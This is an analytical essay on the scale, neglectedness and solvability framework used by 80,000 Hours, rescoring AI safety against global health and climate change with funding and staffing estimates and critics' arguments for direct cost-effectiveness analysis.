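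80,000 Hours accepts that a problem's neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for neglecting it. It gives ageing as an example where the reason may be good. Ageing contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think preventing them would be very hard. 80,000 Hours treats that view as a major reason not to work on ageing now, though it thinks the problem's other advantages might outweigh it.

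Its main defence of neglectedness is that society undervalues some beneficiaries, such as animals and future generations. This defence works even if everyone else is well informed. Suppose society spends money efficiently by its own values but cares about a farmed hen one-hundredth as much as a donor does. Society will stop adding money to work for hens once the next dollar there does only as much good, by its values, as a dollar spent elsewhere. By the donor's values, that next dollar does a hundred times as much good as one spent elsewhere. The donor can work this out from the difference in values, without knowing how much society spends on hens.

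The argument does not help someone who shares society's values but disagrees with it about the facts. That person needs a reason to think others are mistaken, such as the common habit of buying earthquake insurance only after an earthquake. Neglect caused by such a mistake may also be temporary, because people usually start paying attention once a threat becomes obvious. If so, early money for publicity could achieve more than a long career in the field.

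### An extra person

Someone choosing a career needs to know what another worker would add, which can differ greatly from what another dollar would add. A field may have plenty of money but too few specialists, who take years to train. Feng therefore recommends asking whether money, skills or something else is holding the field back.

One reply to *Against neglectedness* suggests measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. In this model, quadrupling the funding doubles what an extra worker adds to the total. But if returns to the total are logarithmic, the larger total makes each addition worth half as much. These effects cancel, so an extra worker's value depends only on how many workers the field already has. In this model, a job-seeker should therefore score neglectedness by staff numbers, even where 80,000 Hours' rule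 of taking the lower score would use money.

Personal fit may matter more than any of the framework's three factors. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. Its scoring adds as many as 4 points for fit, which equals the difference in score it requires to be reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another.

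### The case for estimating directly

Some critics conclude that donors should not base major decisions on the three scores. In the informal version of the framework, if "tractable" means that a given sum solves a large share of a problem, then importance and tractability already give the value of the next dollar. Neglectedness is then redundant, because it is one of several reasons why a dollar might solve a larger or smaller share.

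Neglectedness is not redundant in 80,000 Hours' formula, because users need it to convert a percentage increase in resources into dollars. But anyone who knows the importance, tractability and neglectedness of a problem also knows what another $1 million would achieve. The critics ask why such a person would estimate the three separately, when the framework was meant for people who did not know the answer.

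They would keep a looser version of the framework for early comparisons. It defines tractability as the share of a problem solved per dollar and treats neglectedness as one influence on it. The evaluator then takes three steps:

1. Rank the problems by importance relative to the resources they already get.
2. Compare everything else that affects tractability, such as political opposition, incentives to solve the problem and the need for coordination, as if the problems were equally neglected.
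3. Judge whether these differences are large enough to change the ranking.

Nuclear power, for example, gets less attention than renewable energy but is arguably less popular at any level of funding, and the evaluator has to decide whether its neglect or its unpopularity matters more. The procedure produces no total score, which its supporters consider honest. But the first step has the same trouble with narrow causes, such as helping a single poor person. It also puts problem B ten times ahead of problem A. A ninetyfold difference in tractability reverses that order, but an evaluator using a checklist of political obstacles might not notice it.

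The critics want direct cost-effectiveness analysis for decisions that could move tens of millions of dollars. Choosing between global poverty and climate change would require estimates that spending totals don't provide: how economic growth affects the poor, how much damage a tonne of carbon causes, and whether charities can speed up innovation in clean energy.

#### Pritchett on economic growth

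The critics' most ambitious example comes from the economist Lant Pritchett, who compared direct aid with research and advocacy for economic growth. The Graduation approach, an anti-poverty scheme, produced benefits worth an average of $1,720 for every $1,000 spent across five countries. Pritchett supposed that the world had 40,000 economists costing $150,000 a year each, which comes to $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over fifty years. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in additional output.

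To match the Graduation approach, $300 billion would have to produce about $516 billion in benefits, which is just under 4% of $14 trillion. If the entire profession's only achievement in fifty years had been to raise the probability of China's reforms by 4 percentage points, it would still have been the better investment. Pritchett could make this comparison without knowing the total harm done by slow growth or how neglected growth research was.

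The calculation avoids some hard questions, but it gives the average value of all economists rather than the value of one more. The first few thousand could have supplied all the advice that mattered to China. A donor who used the average to decide whether to fund another economist could be as wrong as one who judged vaccination by its past record. An extra dollar of Chinese output may also do less good than an extra dollar for a very poor household in Ethiopia. Pritchett's figures are a good reason to investigate growth research, but a donor would still have to find out what the field lacks.

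#### Whether three guesses are better than one

A defender of the formula replied using technical AI safety research as an example. He said he would struggle to estimate how much good another $1,000 would do there, or what share of the problem another $100 would solve. He felt somewhat more confident estimating how good a solution would be, how much doubling the resources would achieve and how much people already spend, and he could check whether each figure looked sensible. Another commenter objected that the effect of a 10% budget increase is no easier to predict than that of a fixed sum, since both predictions require some idea of what the whole solution would cost.

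The objection is fair for solvability, which is a guess whether or not the estimate is split. But the charge that the formula presupposes its answer would apply equally to calculating a room's area from its length and width, which people do because they have no tool that measures area directly. In AI safety, splitting the estimate helps with spending, which is easier to find out, but the importance of the problem and the effect of doubling that spending both remain very uncertain.

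The critics and 80,000 Hours disagree less than the argument suggests. The critics accept that scoring saves time when nobody has a sense of what extra money would do, and that it is enough to choose between two problems when one scores higher on all three factors. 80,000 Hours calls ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis sensible when data exist and the options share an outcome. It designed its framework for cases where such analysis is extremely hard, such as political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions.

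### Choosing a method

A donor should skip the three scores when they know what the next money would buy and can find evidence of what similar spending has achieved recently. Health programmes often meet both conditions. One comparison put the cost of saving a child's life with malaria nets at about $7,500. Britain's health service would expect the same sum to add about four months of healthy life. If the estimate for nets describes the places where the next ones will go, a donor can act on it without knowing how much the world spends on malaria.

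Without such evidence, the donor should score the factors and use the scores to draw up a shortlist. They should estimate solvability separately for each problem, because a default value would hide cases like A and B. For a field with fewer than 100 people, the donor should ask what their whole budget would achieve after set-up costs. They should also find out whether anyone has investigated the neglected problems and turned them down.

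The next step is to look for actual projects on the shortlist and estimate their effects directly. *Against neglectedness* argues that even a shallow investigation is much better evidence than neglectedness alone, so a promising project should still be considered even if its field is crowded. For instance, the world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy still found an opportunity to support protein-design work that later won a Nobel Prize.

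## Scoring AI safety

80,000 Hours used to publish point totals for the problems it recommended. It gave risks from artificial intelligence (AI) 27 points and health in poor countries 21. Each point represents a factor of the square root of ten, so the six-point gap implies that an extra person would do about 1,000 times as much good in AI safety (the effort to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophes) as in health in poor countries. Some readers calculate a gap of 729 times because they treat each point as a factor of three.

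### Where the 27 points came from

In 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile of AI risk, Robert Wiblin scored the problem on scale, neglectedness and solvability. He estimated a 1% to 10% chance that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within 100 years, which scored 15 for scale. Funding of about $10 million a year scored 8 for neglectedness. He thought doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, which scored 4 for solvability.

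A scale score of 15 corresponds to a risk of about 3%. Removing 1% of that risk would lower it by 0.03 percentage points. If 100 new workers achieved this together, each would save, on average, about 25,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Nobody had measured the 1%, and Wiblin wrote that progress might be fast or slow.

The score for health is hard to reproduce. People in the least developed countries and India lose between 200 and 500 million years of healthy life annually to easily preventable diseases, which scores about 13 for scale. Health spending there is about $300 billion a year, which scores 0 for neglectedness. For the total to reach 21, solvability would have to score 8, meaning that another $300 billion a year would solve the whole problem. 80,000 Hours either was very optimistic about health spending or used other figures, so the six-point gap between health and AI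 safety was uncertain even before the AI safety field grew.

80,000 Hours' current list ranks problems without giving point totals. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its career guide, puts losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics almost level at the top. Power grabs joined the upper part of the list in 2025, according to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). Staff gather opinions from inside and outside the organisation, but its website director, Arden Koehler, has said there is no formula for combining them. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes her as saying "we make judgement calls".

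The guide suggests that work on AI risks is plausibly 100 times as effective as work on the best global health programmes, which would be a lead of 4 points on the old scale. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI, and it no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so its comparison of AI with health will increasingly rest on old research.

### How large the field is now

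Wiblin estimated that the world spent $3 million on AI safety in 2015 and $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours now uses a deliberately high estimate of $1 billion a year for spending on alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) and control (limiting the damage if they don't). This estimate includes government and grant funding but not what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

People usually put the number of staff working on AI safety in 2025 at about 1,100. This figure comes from a spreadsheet whose compiler searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff numbers from its website. The total is 620 people in technical work and 489 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. About 110 of these people worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, 135 worked at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and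 the United States, and most of the other 860 or so worked at nonprofits, universities and start-ups.

The count contains errors in both directions. One research group appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A member of another group said it had 18 people in technical safety, not the 10 listed. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The compiler included policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, and omitted researchers who work on safety at organisations without a safety label.

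For that last reason, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says 1,100 is probably an undercount and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important AI risks. The 80,000 Hours guide says that around 1,000 people research alignment and control, but it cites the same spreadsheet, in which only about 600 people do technical work.

The money and staff figures are also inconsistent. Dividing $1 billion by 1,100 people gives about $900,000 each, even though the money excludes the companies and the staff count includes them. 80,000 Hours' scoring table assumes $100,000 per worker, which would make 1,100 people equivalent to $110 million. Computing costs might explain part of the difference, but the field could score anything from 4 to 6 for neglectedness, depending on which figure is used.

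### Rescoring with more money

In the table below, AI safety's scale stays at 15 and health in poor countries stays at 21. The only changes are to the spending on AI safety and then to the effect of doubling that spending.

| Annual spending on AI safety | Neglectedness | Total if doubling solves 1% | Lead over health | Lead if doubling solves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8 | 27 | 6 | 8 |
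| $100 million | 6 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| $1 billion | 4 | 23 | 2 | 4 |

If spending on AI safety is $100 million, its lead still just clears the 4 points that 80,000 Hours requires for reasonable confidence. If spending is $1 billion, the comparison is close. For someone choosing a career, who scores neglectedness by staff, the lead is about 4 points if the field has 1,100 people and about 3 if it has 3,000.

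A tenfold rise in solvability would offset a tenfold rise in funding. Solvability may have improved since 2017, because researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on, and 80,000 Hours points to many concrete projects that seem likely to help at least a bit. But Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, admits in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that progress is much harder to verify than in global health. Nobody has good enough evidence to distinguish a solvability score of 4 from a score of 6.

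Disagreement about scale matters just as much. 80,000 Hours reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. On the scoring table, these estimates are worth about 15 and 13 points. With the lower estimate and $1 billion of spending, AI safety's lead over health disappears. With a risk of 10%, the bottom of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's range, the lead rises to 3 points. 80,000 Hours expects that both groups would give higher estimates today.

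Future donations could lower the score further. Suppose Anthropic's founders and staff went on to give $1 billion a year to AI safety. If the field already gets $1 billion a year, its funding would double and its score would fall by 0.6 points. If it gets $100 million, its funding would rise elevenfold and its score would fall by about 2 points. The timing of the donations also matters, because they can't pay for work that has to happen before they arrive.

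### Neither neglect nor crowding settles it

AI safety's neglectedness score is a better guide to the value of an extra dollar for safety than the gap between what companies spend on making AI powerful and what the world spends on safety. People often cite that gap to argue that AI safety needs more workers. In 2017, Wiblin put the companies' spending at over 100 times the world's spending on safety. The ratio is at least as large today, with companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars and safety receiving at most $1 billion. But the neglectedness score has fallen by up to 4 points, because safety spending has grown a hundredfold. Companies' spending on capabilities matters if it makes catastrophe more likely or leaves less time to prevent it, but those effects belong under scale or solvability.

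The opposite argument, that the field is now crowded and people should go elsewhere, is no stronger. It assumes that returns have been falling since 2017, but the field had fewer than 100 people then, so its returns may still have been rising. Some people who have entered since then now train others. One of them is Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team that studies how AI systems work internally.

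The 2017 score was also a poor guide for donors. Wiblin reported that technical work had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, so another dollar might have achieved little despite a neglectedness score of 8. If the 2017 score overstated the value of a donation, comparing it with today's score will exaggerate how much that value has declined.

80,000 Hours says it would have to lower a problem's rank if working on it became common sense. It has responded to AI safety's growth partly by looking for newer, related problems. According to its guide, only tens of people focus directly on AI-enabled power concentration. A field of thirty people would score about 9 for neglectedness, higher than AI risk as a whole scored in 2017. But many of the 489 people in non-technical AI safety also work on laws and institutions that could prevent a power grab. An evaluator who leaves them out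 of the count has to lower the solvability score to allow for their work.

### How much alignment research can solve

Even unlimited alignment research could not bring the risk from AI close to zero. Companies racing each other might not use a safeguard that slowed them down, and a perfectly obedient AI system could help someone seize power. 80,000 Hours accepts that power concentration would remain a danger even if researchers completely solved alignment and control.

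Counting only the part of the risk that alignment research could remove lowers its score less than one might expect. The score falls by 0.6 points if research could remove at most half the risk, and by 2 points if it could remove at most a tenth.

Uncertainty about how hard alignment is can lower the score more. Todd describes three camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think alignment is basically impossible with current methods and want companies to stop building generally capable AI. Others, often at AI companies, expect to solve the problem in the normal course of building these systems. Most of the AI safety community thinks a solution is possible but needs a lot of research and care. Extra research is most valuable if this last group is right, since otherwise it would probably be futile or unnecessary.

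Some invented numbers show how this affects the score. Suppose each view is equally likely to be true.

| If alignment is | Risk of catastrophe | Share removed by doubling research | Fall in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| solved by companies anyway | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| soluble with enough research | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |
| nearly impossible with current methods | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08 |

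The expected fall in risk is about 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the average risk (30%) by the average share removed (2%) would give 0.6 percentage points, which is three times too high and would add an extra point to the score. The error arises because research removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is higher. More generally, 80,000 Hours notes that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be somewhat less solvable.

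*Against neglectedness* raises a different worry, that AI safety work might help only if it is complete, because any deviation from perfect programming could still be disastrous. Few current proposals work that way. Todd hopes to combine many small improvements, including a way to shut down large data centres if AI systems behave alarmingly. He also hopes that researchers can align today's relatively weak systems and use them to help design and monitor stronger ones. Each of these could lower the risk without removing it. Even if safety did depend on one breakthrough of unknown difficulty, extra effort would still raise the chance of success. The worry is more serious if there is a deadline, because research that comes close to a solution but finishes after a catastrophe would not have prevented any of the harm.

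### AI safety and climate change

In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, someone writing for 80,000 Hours responded to the complications Oesterheld raised with neglectedness. The commenter's quick impression was that these complications probably narrow AI safety's lead over climate change but don't reverse it, and that 80,000 Hours already believed the gap was smaller than the scores implied. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) has since moved climate change down from the most pressing group to sit alongside global health.

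The old list gave extreme climate change 20 points, 7 fewer than AI. Raising AI safety's funding to $1 billion cuts that lead to 3, which is a close call. Climate funding has grown too, however, and the size of the correction depends on which climate money the evaluator counts:

- Philanthropy alone is $6–10 billion a year. Compared with $1 billion for AI safety, this gives AI an advantage of up to 2 points for neglectedness.
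- Government and grant funding is about $100 billion, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, which gives AI an advantage of 4 points.
- All climate finance is about $1.6 trillion, which gives AI an advantage of more than 6 points.

The $100 billion figure is the fairest comparison with the $1 billion for AI, because both cover government and grant money. The $1.6 trillion figure includes commercial investment, so a fair comparison with it would add AI companies' own safety spending to the AI figure.

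Most of the remaining disagreement is about scale. Todd argues that climate change will be hugely destructive but is unlikely to end civilisation. He notes that the worst scenarios in the latest report from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change involve 6ºC of warming and would leave most of the Earth habitable. He also considers a pessimistic forecast that climate change will cut world output by 30%. If the economy otherwise grew sixfold by the end of the century, people would still be 4.2 times as rich as today.

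This is a reasonable argument against treating climate change as a likely cause of extinction. It is much weaker as an argument about suffering, since average income barely reflects the loss to a farmer near the equator whose maize harvest falls by a quarter. It also depends on economic growth continuing through the warming. The 80,000 Hours reply is plausible for people who judge problems mainly by extinction risk and accept its estimate for AI. Someone who has a lower estimate, or who cares most about harm to the world's poorest people, could apply the formula correctly and reverse the order.

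### Estimating the benefit directly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for reducing existential risk that needs no figure for neglectedness. Existential risks are those that could cause extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he used 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of the number of future lives the Earth could support. Reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

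The calculation shows how valuable a tiny reduction in risk would be, but a donor also needs evidence that a particular grant would produce one. A grant that raised the risk by the same amount would do as much harm as the reduction would do good. Wiblin warned that this can easily happen in strategy and policy work, for instance if researchers encourage an arms race by promoting AI as a source of military advantage.

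80,000 Hours makes a more modest estimate that ignores future generations. It says 10,000 determined people could plausibly lower AI risk by 1%, which it equates with saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 per person. It thinks this is perhaps 20 times what someone could achieve by donating to global health throughout a career.

The estimate depends on whether "1%" means a percentage point or a share of the risk. Eighty million is 1% of everyone alive, so the group would have to lower the risk by a full percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. If the group instead removed 1% of a 10% risk, the risk would fall only to 9.9%, and each person would save 800 lives, about twice the figure for global health. With a 5% risk, the two careers would save about the same number of lives. Like Pritchett's figure for economists, the estimate is an average over the whole group.

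A donor can get closer to an answer by looking for specific work that lacks funding. Coefficient Giving has published a long list of possible projects in technical AI safety, and 80,000 Hours names power concentration and the moral status of digital minds as areas where very few people work. These lists show work that too few people are doing, or none, but a lack of money may not be the reason.

Talent was the scarcer input for technical research in 2017. The number of technical staff has since grown by roughly 21% a year, but this doesn't show whether the shortage has ended. Political support could now be scarcer than talent. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, governments need to stop companies from building dangerous systems, and more alignment research won't bring that about. In the 2025 spreadsheet, only about 80 people worked for organisations classed as advocacy. But this is another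 argument from neglectedness, and a donor would still need evidence that more campaigners could change the law.

Organisations' hiring records would help to show whether money or qualified people are scarcer. If a research group has turned away strong applicants because it couldn't pay them, a donation could let it hire one of them. If it has funded posts that it can't fill, a qualified applicant would add more than another donor.
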